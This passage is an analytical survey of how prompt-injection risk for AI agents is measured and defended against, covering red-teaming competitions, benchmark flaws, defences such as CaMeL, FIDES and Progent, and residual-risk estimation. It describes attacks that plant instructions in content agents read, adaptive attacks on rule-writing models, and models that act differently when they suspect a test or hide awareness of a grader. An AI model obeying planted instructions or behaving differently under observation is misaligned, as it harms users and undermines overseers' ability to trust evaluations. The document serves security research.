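Even an attacker free to use any technique may neglect an effective one. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, with 150 attempts at each. When Google restricted the attacker to a single family of attacks, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that family too, but evidently didn't use it as effectively.

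Coverage can also be low because the target is robust. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI tried to write an attack for every technique on the list, but only nine of the 34 appeared in its successful attacks. Damianakis and Psounis count only techniques that worked at least once. For a robust system, readers also need to know which techniques the testers tried without success.

None of these figures is a share of all possible attacks. AutoPI's 31 out of 34 is 91% of one list, and other researchers divide attacks differently. Dziemian and colleagues, for example, sorted the attempts in their competition into 27 strategies. Researchers also can't easily agree on which attacks are new. GPT-Red found one class of attacks that OpenAI describes as novel, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had already listed a very similar one among the common strategies of the 2025 competition.

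Ecologists use the number of species seen only once in a survey to estimate how many species the survey missed. Testers could estimate the number of undiscovered attack techniques in the same way, but the estimate would cover only those the same attackers would find if they kept searching as before, not those a new attacker might find by searching differently.

Nobody can say what share of possible attack families has been tried. CAISI calls the space of possible attacks in ordinary language "enormous" and lists covering it efficiently among the unsolved problems of security testing. A tester can still report which techniques on a named list they tried, how many attempts they made with each and which techniques worked.

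### Do competitions overstate or understate the risk?

Competitions give attackers advantages that criminals rarely have. In Gray Swan's later competition, participants saw the agent's whole prior conversation, knew exactly which action they had to trigger and could try again after seeing the agent's response. They could also win money without risking arrest. Gray Swan asked developers to switch off any safeguards they normally run around their models. For these reasons, Dziemian and colleagues call their attack success rates an "upper bound" on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn.

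The published rates are a reasonable forecast of how often ordinary attackers succeed, but they don't limit what a determined attacker can do, because someone who finds an attack that works can keep using it. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, at least half worked again, which is about a hundred times the published rate.

The competition also limited its attackers. They had three weeks, could place text in only one fixed position and couldn't continue the attack over several turns. Each combination of model and scenario received an average of about 600 attempts and $90 in prize money. A criminal group that wanted one company's data could spend far more on that single target and choose a scenario that the organisers hadn't thought of.

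A newer competition removes some of these differences. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Gray Swan and several AI developers are offering large prizes for indirect injections that work on production agents, meaning models inside the software that customers use. Participants again have three weeks.

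## How test conditions change the result

Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts when the model browsed the web and in 0.45% when it wrote code. Both figures come from the system card Anthropic published with Opus 5 in July 2026. A reader who saw only one of them would misjudge how often attacks succeed in the other setting.

Besides choosing the attacker, testers decide what kind of work the agent does, whether it reasons before acting, which safeguards are on, which benchmark supplies the tasks and what counts as a success. Any of these can change the result as much as switching models.

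### Browsing, coding and computer use

The table shows Anthropic's results for four models without safeguards, all using extended thinking, where the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. The first three columns give the share of attempts that succeeded, and the last gives success within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's IPI benchmark.

| Model | Browser | Coding | Computer use | IPI, within 15 tries |
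|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 5.9% |

Each column compares the models under the same conditions. Comparisons along a row are harder to interpret because Anthropic used different attackers for different surfaces. Professional red-teamers supplied the browser attacks. Shade supplied the others, after practising on earlier models for coding and directly on the test cases for computer use. The rate for Mythos 5 is 66 times as high in browsing as in coding, and the difference in attackers may be part of the reason.

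The ranking of the models also changes between tests. Sonnet 5 has the lowest rate of the four in the browser and coding tests but the highest on the IPI benchmark. Opus 4.8's browser rate was 34 times Sonnet 5's, yet its IPI rate is slightly lower. A stronger attacker would normally raise every model's rate without changing the ranking. Attacks developed on one model could change it, because they may work especially well on that model, but Anthropic doesn't say which models the red-teamers practised on.

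The rates overstate Sonnet 5's lead over Opus 5 in the browser. Attacks broke 9 of the 129 scenarios against Sonnet 5 and 11 against Opus 5, a difference that could easily be chance. Within the broken scenarios, attacks succeeded more reliably against Opus 5, in about 43% of attempts compared with about 13% against Sonnet 5. Mythos 5 failed in 71 scenarios, so chance can't explain its poor result.

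### Reasoning on or off

Anthropic also ran three of the models without extended thinking. Each cell gives the attack success rate with thinking off, then on:

| Model | Browser | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.8% → 31.5% | 17.44% → 7.03% | 6.21% → 7.14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.30% → 3.70% | 0.41% → 0.56% | 0.39% → 0.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.01% → 0.93% | 0.29% → 0.31% | 6.04% → 2.25% |

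For Opus 4.8, thinking nearly doubled the rate in the browser and more than halved it in coding. The number of broken scenarios also rose from 60 to 81 in the browser and fell from 38 to 23 in coding. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. Reasoning might help a model detect that an instruction didn't come from the user, but it might also give the model more chances to conclude wrongly that the instruction is legitimate.

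The changes for Opus 5 are much smaller. In computer use, thinking added only four successes in 2,800 attempts.

This setting also affects how large an improvement a developer can report. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the browser rate fell by a factor of 8.5 with thinking on and by a factor of about 4 with it off. Both figures are correct, but a customer who runs the model without thinking should use the second.

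### Which safeguards were on

"With safeguards" means different things in different parts of the same system card. Anthropic added only probes (its name for the content scanners) in the coding and computer use tests, but in the browser tests it used auto mode, which adds the action classifier.

The probes' effect depended on the surface. For Opus 5 with thinking on, they cut the attack success rate from 0.56% to 0.18% in coding and from 0.54% to 0.25% in computer use. With thinking off, the computer-use rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43%, a difference of one successful attack, which is probably due to chance.

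In the browser test, attacks broke no scenarios against Opus 5 in auto mode, with thinking on or off. With one trial per scenario, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of scenarios broken. Results for the other models are stronger evidence that auto mode works, because attacks broke more scenarios when those models were unguarded. Attacks broke 71 scenarios against unguarded Mythos 5 and none in auto mode. For Opus 4.8 with thinking on, the number fell from 81 to 1.

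But Anthropic doesn't say whether the red-teamers could adapt their attacks to auto mode, as Rehberger later did. The zeros also hide large differences between the models. If an attacker found a way past auto mode, a user of Mythos 5 would have much less protection left than a user of Sonnet 5.

Anthropic says the two layers of auto mode fail independently because one checks incoming data and the other checks outgoing actions. The chance that both miss an attack is

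P(probe misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the probe missed)

If each of two layers misses 10% of attacks and the misses are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If both layers miss the same attacks, 10% do. The layers check different things, which gives some reason to expect the lower figure, but Anthropic doesn't report how often each layer fails on its own in the browser test, so readers can't test that expectation.

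The test also leaves out a configuration that customers use. Anthropic ran it in Claude Cowork, its product for office work, which keeps probes on even when auto mode is off. Anthropic published rates only for no safeguards and for auto mode, so there is no figure for customers who use Cowork without auto mode. With Opus 5, their rate for these attacks is presumably between zero and about 4%.

Press coverage can obscure this distinction. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* mentions that the result applies to Anthropic's own software, but its headline names only the model. The model alone failed in 11 scenarios with thinking and 15 without it.

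Comparisons between companies have a similar problem. On the IPI benchmark, Anthropic tested its own models without safeguards but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. If OpenAI's service included them, GPT-5.6 Sol without them would be easier to attack than its published attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 tries suggests. Permissions also affect the success rate. In the Trajectory Labs test, the same attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about three times as often in Codex's Full Access mode as under Auto-review.

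### The same defence on different benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested simple defences on four benchmarks with the same model, GPT-4o. Besides AgentDojo, they used Agent Security Bench, InjecAgent and Tau-bench, a set of customer-service conversations to which they added attempts to steal data. These are the attack success rates:

| Defence | AgentDojo | Agent Security Bench | InjecAgent | Tau-bench |
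|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 68.8% | 8.3% | 56.1% |
| Marks around untrusted text | 41.7% | 71.2% | 5.1% | 52.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 27.8% | 69.1% | 1.0% | 52.7% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 16.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Repeating the user's request halves the rate on AgentDojo and cuts it by almost 90% on InjecAgent, but makes little or no difference on the other two benchmarks. A developer who tested this defence only on AgentDojo would expect far more protection than it gives on Tau-bench. Both the attacks and the tasks vary between benchmarks, so the table doesn't show which causes the difference.

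A flaw in the test explains part of the results in the Agent Security Bench column. This benchmark splits each request into two smaller tasks and asks the agent to choose tools for each. It then adds the attacker's tool to the agent's selection, even if the agent didn't choose it, and counts any use of that tool as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the undefended agent choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%, which means most of the original successes occurred because the benchmark had added the attacker's tool.

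Its measure of useful work is also unreliable. The tools return fixed answers whatever the agent asks, and the benchmark checks only whether the agent called the right tools, so some models scored perfectly by calling every one available. InjecAgent doesn't measure useful work, so its results wouldn't show a loss like the one on Tau-bench, where an input detector allowed no successful attacks but cut benign utility from 51.7% to 6.9%.

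Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using results from Agent Security Bench and InjecAgent for security evaluations and use their corrected version of AgentDojo instead. They have an interest in this recommendation because they propose the Sanitizer, and part of their argument is that the existing benchmarks are too easy for it. But other researchers can check the flaws in the benchmarks' code, and the forced tool made defences, including the Sanitizer, look worse.

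*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a platform for running the same defences on many benchmarks. One defence, PISanitizer, comes from Geng's earlier work and removes suspected injections from incoming text. It cut the attack success rate from 42% to 7% on AgentDojo, but on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, the rate was 38% with the defence and 37% without it. PIGuard, by contrast, cut the rate to zero on WASP, but 15% of attacks still succeeded on AgentDojo.

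The WASP result needs some caution because both the tasks and the scoring differed from AgentDojo's. Geng and colleagues used a single page from each of WASP's 84 cases instead of a live website, and a language model judged the results.

Their own datasets allow a cleaner comparison. The next table shows results for one model, Qwen3-4B, under the simplest attack, in which the planted text only states the attacker's request. The model either answers questions about short passages or summarises long government reports.

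| Defence | Attack success, short passages | Attack success, long reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 85% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 25% |
| PIGuard | 15% | 80% |
| PromptGuard | 24% | 85% |
| DataSentinel | 47% | 13% |

Without a defence, attacks succeed at almost the same rate in short passages and long reports. PIGuard stops most attacks in the short passages but hardly any in the long reports, where PromptGuard stops none. One likely reason is that the planted text is only a small part of a long document, although the task also changes. DataSentinel seems to do better on long reports because it also rejects harmless ones. With no attack present, it cut the summaries' quality score from 0.24 to 0.06.

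### What the benchmark counts as harm

Results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 show how much the attacker's goal and the scoring rule can matter. In Gray Swan's competition, skilled people who could revise their attacks succeeded in 1.0% of attempts against the model. Yet PIArena's plain attack succeeded 31% of the time on short passages.

The two tests defined a successful attack differently. In the competition, an attacker usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and hide it from the user. In PIArena, the model has no tools, and an attack succeeds if the answer includes, for example, an advertisement, a phishing link or a false report that the service is unavailable. The competition result is therefore more relevant to a company worried about stolen files, and the PIArena result is more relevant to one whose assistant summarises product reviews.

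In some cases, the attacker's goal is so close to the user's that there is no separate instruction to detect. Geng and colleagues planted false information in documents that a model used to answer factual questions. The false answer appeared 81% of the time both with no defence and with PIGuard. The only defence that nearly always prevented it did so by rejecting almost every document, harmless or not. A low success rate for planted commands is therefore little evidence that a defence stops planted falsehoods.

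### Research tasks and real applications

In *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that real applications were more vulnerable than typical research set-ups. They combined 37 applications with 185 attacker tasks and 21 ways of presenting those tasks, for a total of 143,745 queries. On Llama 3, a small open model, attacks succeeded 32.0% of the time in real applications and 11.9% in laboratory tasks. The rate for the most vulnerable application was 66%. The two other models in the main experiment, Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini, showed the same pattern.

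Cui and colleagues' "37 real-world applications" consist of 30 real applications and seven laboratory tasks. For the real ones, they took published instructions from GPTs, the custom assistants that people build on ChatGPT, and ran them on their own models. They didn't attack the live products because that could cause harm, and they left out tools so that they could isolate the model's response to the text. The experiment therefore compares real instructions with laboratory instructions and doesn't measure how vulnerable any finished product is.

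Cui and colleagues explain the difference by how broad the tasks are. A laboratory task such as classifying a sentence leaves little room for other requests, whereas a general assistant may treat a planted request as another request from its user. This explanation is plausible, but broader tasks also make a successful attack harder to define. Many of the planted tasks were harmless, such as correcting grammar, and they counted an attack as successful if the reply addressed the planted task without refusing it. They acknowledge that for some open-ended applications it is hard to say whether the planted content is off-task.

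Researchers handled this ambiguity differently in an older test of live products. *Prompt Injection attack against LLM-integrated Applications* (2023) reports that existing attacks were "not notably effective" against ten commercial applications. Two chatbots answered the testers' questions, but the researchers decided that answering questions was those products' purpose. Cui and colleagues' rule would count such answers as successful attacks. The 2023 result covers only three existing kinds of attack, so it doesn't show that the products were secure. It is still a reason not to assume that every real application is weaker than a laboratory task.

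The difference between laboratory and real instructions matters most when testers choose a defence. With the training method SecAlign, 0.39% of attacks succeeded in the laboratory tasks and 10.18% in the real applications. With StruQ, another training method, 1.16% succeeded in the laboratory tasks and 0.30% in the real applications. On average, the defences reduced attack success by about 72% in the laboratory and 56% in the real applications.

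A defence's effect also depends on the underlying model. Adding a warning to ignore unrelated instructions cut the attack success rate by about a fifth on Llama 3 (from 29.9% to 24.3%) and by about two-thirds on GPT-4o-mini (from 19.3% to 6.3%).

### When the model suspects a test

A model may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) examines what Anthropic had published about this for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, on transcripts from its automated behaviour audit. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this influence a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

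A model's statements aren't a reliable guide to whether it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic reported that Opus 5 voiced such suspicions less often than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, but its internal analysis still found cases where the model was aware of a grader and didn't mention it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its risk assessment the possibility that awareness of testing is more common than the company believes.

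No one appears to have published a measurement of how this suspicion affects prompt-injection results. The 43% comes from a general audit of behaviour, not from injection tests, and cheema points out that even there Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect's direction or size. The measured attack success rate could be too low if a suspicious model is more careful than usual, or too high if it follows a planted instruction because it treats the situation as having no real consequences.

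A simple calculation shows how large the first effect could be. Let s be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, a the attack success rate in those runs, and b the rate in the others. The measured rate is then

s × a + (1 − s) × b

Suppose that suspicion gives complete protection, so a is zero, and that a deployed model is never suspicious. The deployed rate would then be b, which is the measured rate divided by 1 − s. That is 1.75 times the measured rate if s is 43%, and ten times if s is 90%. The calculation assumes that the suspicious runs are otherwise like the rest, which may not be true, since unrealistic scenarios may both arouse suspicion and contain unconvincing attacks.

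If a test records no successful attacks, this correction leaves the estimated attack success rate at zero, because zero divided by any positive number is zero. But if suspicion protects the model, only the runs without suspicion provide evidence about deployment, so the effective sample is smaller and the upper bound on the rate is higher.

Testers could run each scenario in two versions that differ only in how artificial the setting looks, to measure how much signs of a test change the model's behaviour. They would need to distinguish a response to those signs from recognition of the injection, because a deployed model should recognise injections.

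### What must match the deployed product

tairc notes that NIST's guidance on generative AI warns against drawing conclusions about a system's performance from narrow or unsystematic tests. For prompt injection, a published rate can apply to a deployed product only if the two agree on the following points, or if someone has shown that the difference doesn't matter:

- the model, its exact version and its reasoning setting
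- the safeguards that are switched on, the permission mode and the actions that still need human approval
- the tools the agent can use, the data it can reach and the software that connects them
- the kind and length of the content it reads, and how open-ended its tasks are
- the harm that counts as a successful attack

Some differences between the test and the product have predictable effects. If the product can't send data to outsiders, attacks that depend on sending data will fail, so a test that allowed sending overstates that part of the risk. Other effects are hard to predict. Turning on reasoning helped Opus 4.8 in one test and hurt it in another, and the same input detector worked on short passages but not on long reports. When the effect is hard to predict, the tester has to run the product's actual configuration.

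Newer versions also need their own tests, because changing models does not always improve resistance on every surface. Anthropic reported in September that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its system card. But Mythos 5, while far harder to attack than Opus 4.8 in coding, was about equally easy to attack in the browser.

Even if each part of a test matches the product, the mix of tasks may differ. Suppose an agent running Mythos 5 without safeguards does coding for nine-tenths of its tasks and browsing for one-tenth, and meets attacks equally often in both. Using Anthropic's attack success rates, the average is 0.9 × 0.45% + 0.1 × 29.7%, or about 3.4%, and browsing accounts for almost nine-tenths of the successful attacks. The figure is rough because the attackers differed between the two tests, but the coding result alone would understate the rate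 by a factor of more than seven.

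## Defences that enforce rules outside the model, and what a proof covers

A measured success rate holds only for attacks and conditions like those in the test. Some defences can support a stronger claim, because ordinary program code controls which actions go ahead, whatever the model outputs. If the code blocks every payment above $100, no wording on a web page can cause a $200 payment.

"Certified" can therefore mean three different things when people apply it to a defence:

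| Kind of certification | Example | What it supports | Attacks it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical bound | 720 independent attempts, no successes | By the rule of three, a success rate of at most about 0.42% | Those drawn in the same way as the sample |
| Survival of a campaign | Skilled attackers try for three weeks and fail | Breaking the system takes more than that effort | Those the attackers thought of |
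| Proof | Code blocks email to any address not on a list | The email tool cannot send to any other address | All of them, as long as the assumptions hold |

The first two depend on who attacked and how. A proof doesn't, but it covers only the class of action it describes.

### CaMeL on a simple email task

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses two language models. The privileged model plans the work and never reads untrusted content, while the quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

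1. The privileged model sees only this request and turns it into a short program. The program fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. The email came from outside, so it counts as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model returns an address. The address derives from the email, so it is untrusted too. The text of the reminder comes from the user's request and stays trusted.
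4. Before the reminder goes out, program code checks a policy. Fetching email is always allowed, but sending it requires a trusted recipient. If the address is one the user's policy already trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise CaMeL can ask the user.

A planted instruction in the email can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but it can't add a step to the program, because the program was complete before either model read the email. Willison proposed the two-model design in 2023, and he writes that he learned from the CaMeL paper that his design left the address unprotected. The labels and the policy check add that protection.

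The plan itself can give strangers some influence. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) says that only planned actions can run, provided the quarantined model doesn't control which steps the program takes. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes a version of CaMeL for several cooperating agents, in which untrusted data can determine which of the plan's existing branches runs. If one branch sends a calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, a stranger can trigger it by asking.

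### FIDES and Progent

Microsoft's FIDES also labels data, but its agent can plan one step at a time. It stores untrusted results outside the planning model's context and gives the model only a name for each (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Program code then applies two main rules. An action with consequences may go ahead only if untrusted content did not influence it, and data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. If the planner needs information from the hidden text, a quarantined model can supply it in a restricted form, such as a yes-or-no answer, which limits the influence of any planted text to one bit.

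The formal guarantee for FIDES covers secrets that the agent copies directly into outgoing data, but an observer might still infer something about the secrets from the order of the agent's actions. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee because ruling out such inferences would block too many ordinary tasks.

Progent doesn't label data. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, restrict the agent with rules about which tools it may call and with which arguments. A language model writes the rules for each task and proposes updates as the agent works. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, then compares the new rules with the old ones. Updates that only remove permissions take effect automatically, while any update that adds one needs approval. If Aᵢ is the set of permitted calls after update i, then between approvals

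A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …

This means permissions can shrink but can't grow unless someone agrees. The proof doesn't show that the initial set A₀, which a language model chose, was right.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi, He and colleagues measured the 1.0% while automatically approving every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee gave no protection in that test. When a security-conscious person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of updates needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still depends on a language model to filter out malicious instructions when it updates the rules. The solver's check resolves this problem only if users review expansions carefully.

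### What the guarantee assumes

A policy can be wrong. If an outsider's address is on the list of trusted recipients, CaMeL will send email there exactly as instructed.

Labels can also be wrong. AgentDojo has no trust labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. The labels FIDES used therefore matched the attacks perfectly, which no operator can count on. Narisetty and colleagues point out that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it. These systems also treat the user's request as trusted, including any text from a stranger that the user pasted into it.

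The code that tracks the labels must also be correct. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found cases where CaMeL's interpreter treats a value as public although it depends on a secret, and others where untrusted text becomes trusted. CaMeL has no formal proof that its labels always follow the data. Garby and colleagues built an interpreter that has a machine-checked proof of this property. Even with a correct interpreter, the guarantee depends on other components. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the user, the planning model and the tools' own code are trustworthy, so their guarantees don't cover malicious tools.

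*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) sets out such assumptions in unusual detail. It compares an agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and the same monitor (the code that allows or blocks each action) but never obeys untrusted content. The agent is secure if anything an attacker can learn about the user's data through an injection is something that some input would also have revealed through the twin. The main theorem is that an agent is secure in this sense, whatever its plan, if its monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted content.

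The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single tool call, that the attacker can't see the timing of the agent's steps, and that neither the secrets nor the monitor's responses affect when the model obeys an injection. It also assumes that the monitor controls every tool call and every reading of untrusted content, which is false for an agent with an unmonitored browser. The proofs cover only leaks, so they don't cover a hijacked payment that reveals nothing.

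Finally, these designs work best when the agent's actions don't depend on what it reads. Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks by whether one fixed sequence of actions would work whatever the data contained. Going by their percentages, 20 of the 97 tasks have no such sequence, including about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every action as it goes, as many current agents do, because they have no fixed plan to give the twin.

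### What the guarantee leaves open

An attacker can do harm through actions the policy permits. Garby and colleagues tested their own agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Both came from the same case, in which the user asks the agent to pay whatever a file says and the attacker has changed the file. The proof still holds, because the agent was allowed to use the file in this way. When Garby and colleagues removed that permission, the attack failed, but legitimate tasks of the same kind failed too. CaMeL's developers met the same case and placed it outside their threat model.

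With policy checks on, AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, which Costa and colleagues reduced to zero after inspecting them by hand. The cases they removed across all their planners included calls that the policy had blocked, actions that it permitted, and attacks that changed only the text of an answer. Their zero therefore means only that no attack broke the policy. The policy checks still made a large difference, since 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES without them.

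An attack can also corrupt an answer without any forbidden action. If a user asks for a summary of three emails, one email may cause the quarantined model to produce an empty summary, and FIDES will deliver that summary to the right person. Progent doesn't address attacks on text output.

Approvals leave some decisions to a person, who may stop reading the requests carefully. An approval can also be too broad. Dongol shows that if a user approves the next use of a tool, a hijacked agent can use that approval for a different message. Approving the exact message prevents this, although an attacker who can observe timing may still learn something.

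Published figures for lost work vary widely:

| Defence and test | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, AgentDojo under attack | 84% | 77% | Narisetty and colleagues, citing CaMeL's developers |
| CaMeL's policy checks, banking tasks, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% | Garby and colleagues |
| FIDES with policy checks, AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 84.3% | 50.0% | Costa and colleagues (average of four environments) |
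| Progent, part of AgentDojo under attack, Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 27.1% | Narisetty and colleagues |

The second row compares CaMeL with and without its policy checks, while the others compare a defended agent with an undefended one. That row also covers only 16 tasks, each run three times, but a second model showed a similar drop. Better models may reduce the loss. With OpenAI's o1 in place of GPT-4o, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

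More open-ended work has the opposite effect. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a rival defence, reports that CaMeL completed no tasks in any setting on AgentDyn, the benchmark in which every task requires replanning. Li and colleagues found that Progent also lost much of its utility there, because accurate rules are hard to write for a large set of tools.

### An adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues warned in June 2026 that researchers had validated these systems only on fixed attack sets, as they had once done with input detectors. They make this claim about every such system in their abstract, but acknowledge in the paper that Progent's developers also tried adaptive attacks, which had success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

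The warning applies to everything the proof leaves out, such as bad rules, missing labels, bugs and permitted actions. If the code actually rules out an action, the choice of attack makes no difference and the warning doesn't apply.

Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent themselves. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. They paired eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments with every attacker goal in that environment, and ran each pair three times. Their adaptive attack targeted the language model that updates the rules, the only part of Progent that isn't fixed program code.

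| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack. The agent resisted the workspace attacks even without Progent, so those results lower every average but don't show whether Progent helps. Across the other two environments, the attack success rate fell from about 39% to about 6% with Progent.

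The 2.6% is much weaker evidence. An attacker who knows about Progent can still use the standard attack, so the adaptive rate should never be lower than the standard one. Taking the more successful attack in each environment gives an average of 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues suggest that their changes also made the attack less persuasive to the agent. They didn't run the adaptive attack on the undefended agent, so readers can't tell how well it works without a defence.

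All three runs used the same cases and attack, so the small variation between them doesn't help with this problem. Progent's settings also allowed the rules to expand during the test, so the result doesn't measure the version in which permissions can only shrink. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds tools of this kind, conclude only that the result is "consistent with" the idea that such defences are harder to break. They list stronger optimised attacks and attacks that use only permitted actions as the next experiments.

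### A filter with no recorded leaks

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) reports no leaks through a program-code filter that checks the model's output. The paper reports 15,000 attacks on the filter, used alone or with other defences, but it describes six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would total 30,000.

This result comes from a narrow test. The developer's instructions to a chatbot contained three secrets, such as a database access code, and the attacker, who was the user, tried to make the chatbot reveal them. This is direct injection, with no third party or tools involved. The filter blocked any reply that contained pieces of the instructions word for word. The scoring program also looked for exact matches with the secrets, the chatbot's name or at least seven consecutive words from the instructions.

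A reworded or encoded secret would therefore pass the filter and not be counted as a leak. The study acknowledges this weakness in both the filter and the scoring. The count of zero shows that the filter worked as intended, which its designers could also have established by reading its code. It puts no upper bound on leaks in any other form, and neither would 30,000 more attacks scored the same way.

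By the study's own measure, combining all of the defences except the filter didn't leak a whole secret either. Of 5,000 attacks on this combination, 23 leaked something, but the highest severity score was 0.10, and a single complete secret adds 0.30.

An exact filter can still be useful for passwords and access codes, which an operator can list in advance. It is much less suitable for an assistant that handles email, because nobody can list every private fact in an inbox, an outsider can learn a fact from a paraphrase, and the assistant has to show the same information to its user. A filter on replies also doesn't check what an agent sends through its tools. The study recommends a stronger protection for credentials, which is to let a separate service use them and keep them out of the model's input so that the model can't reveal them.

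### Does the risk only move into the policy?

Willison argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because attackers will look for the 1% of attacks that work. He writes that if protection against SQL injection failed 1% of the time, attackers would break into systems at once. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection without having to recognise malicious input, which supports his argument. By this standard, a system is secure only if there is a guarantee about what it can do.

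A drawback of these defences is that someone still has to decide what the system may do. CaMeL's developers say that users must write and maintain security policies. Willison says that even he has trouble with such policies, after two decades of work on application security. Dongol points out that a monitor that blocks every action is secure by his definition, so a proof of security can't show that a policy is good. A mistake in a policy may also be worse than an unreliable detector, because an attack that exploits the mistake can work every time.

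Moving the risk into the policy is still an improvement when the policy is short and specific. People can read it before an attack, correct it once and rely on the correction, and program code applies it whatever an attacker writes. These advantages shrink as the policy grows, or when a language model writes a new one for each task. Operators will also want to loosen a policy that stops useful work. Garby and colleagues let their agent mark some untrusted data as acceptable, which raised the share of tasks it completed from 62.5% to 75.0% with one model. With another model, this permission let through the two successful attacks.

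"Secure" is therefore accurate for a particular action under stated assumptions. For example, an operator could justifiably claim that an agent's email tool cannot write to anyone outside the company. No proof described here supports the claim that an agent is secure against prompt injection in general. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper that accepts this limit and proposes designs that deliberately stop agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". These designs suit an agent with a narrow job, but they don't help a user who wants an assistant to read a stranger's email and act on it. Narisetty and colleagues say the deepest open problem in this area is which tasks of this kind can be secured.

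## From success rates to residual risk

An attack success rate is the chance that an attack works once the agent encounters it. An operator deciding whether to let an agent read the company's email also needs to know how many attacks will arrive and how much damage a successful one could do. Together, these three quantities determine the residual risk, which is the chance and size of the harm that remains once the defences are in place.

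NIST's glossary entry *residual risk* defines the term as the "portion of risk remaining after security measures have been applied". BCMpedia's *Residual Risk*, a page in a business continuity wiki, reproduces a similar definition from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), with a note that residual risk "can contain unidentified risk". Residual risk therefore includes the risk from attacks that nobody has thought of, even though no test has measured it.

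NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact. To assess likelihood, an assessor first estimates how likely someone is to start an attack within a stated period, and then how likely an attack is to cause harm once started. Security tests measure only the second likelihood, because the testers start every attack themselves.

Two companies can therefore run the same agent, with the same 0.2% success rate, and face very different risks. One lets the agent read only internal documents and gives it no way to send anything out. The other connects it to a public mailbox and lets it pay invoices.

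### The parts of the calculation

For each attack family, the expected harm per month is

n × s × c × h

Here n is the number of hostile items of that family the agent meets in a month, s is the chance that the model follows one, c is the chance that the other controls then fail to stop the action, and h is the average harm from an action that gets through. Adding the results for all families gives the total expected harm per month. If testers measured the success rate on the whole product with its safeguards on, that rate already equals s × c, and multiplying it by the classifier's miss rate would count the classifier twice.

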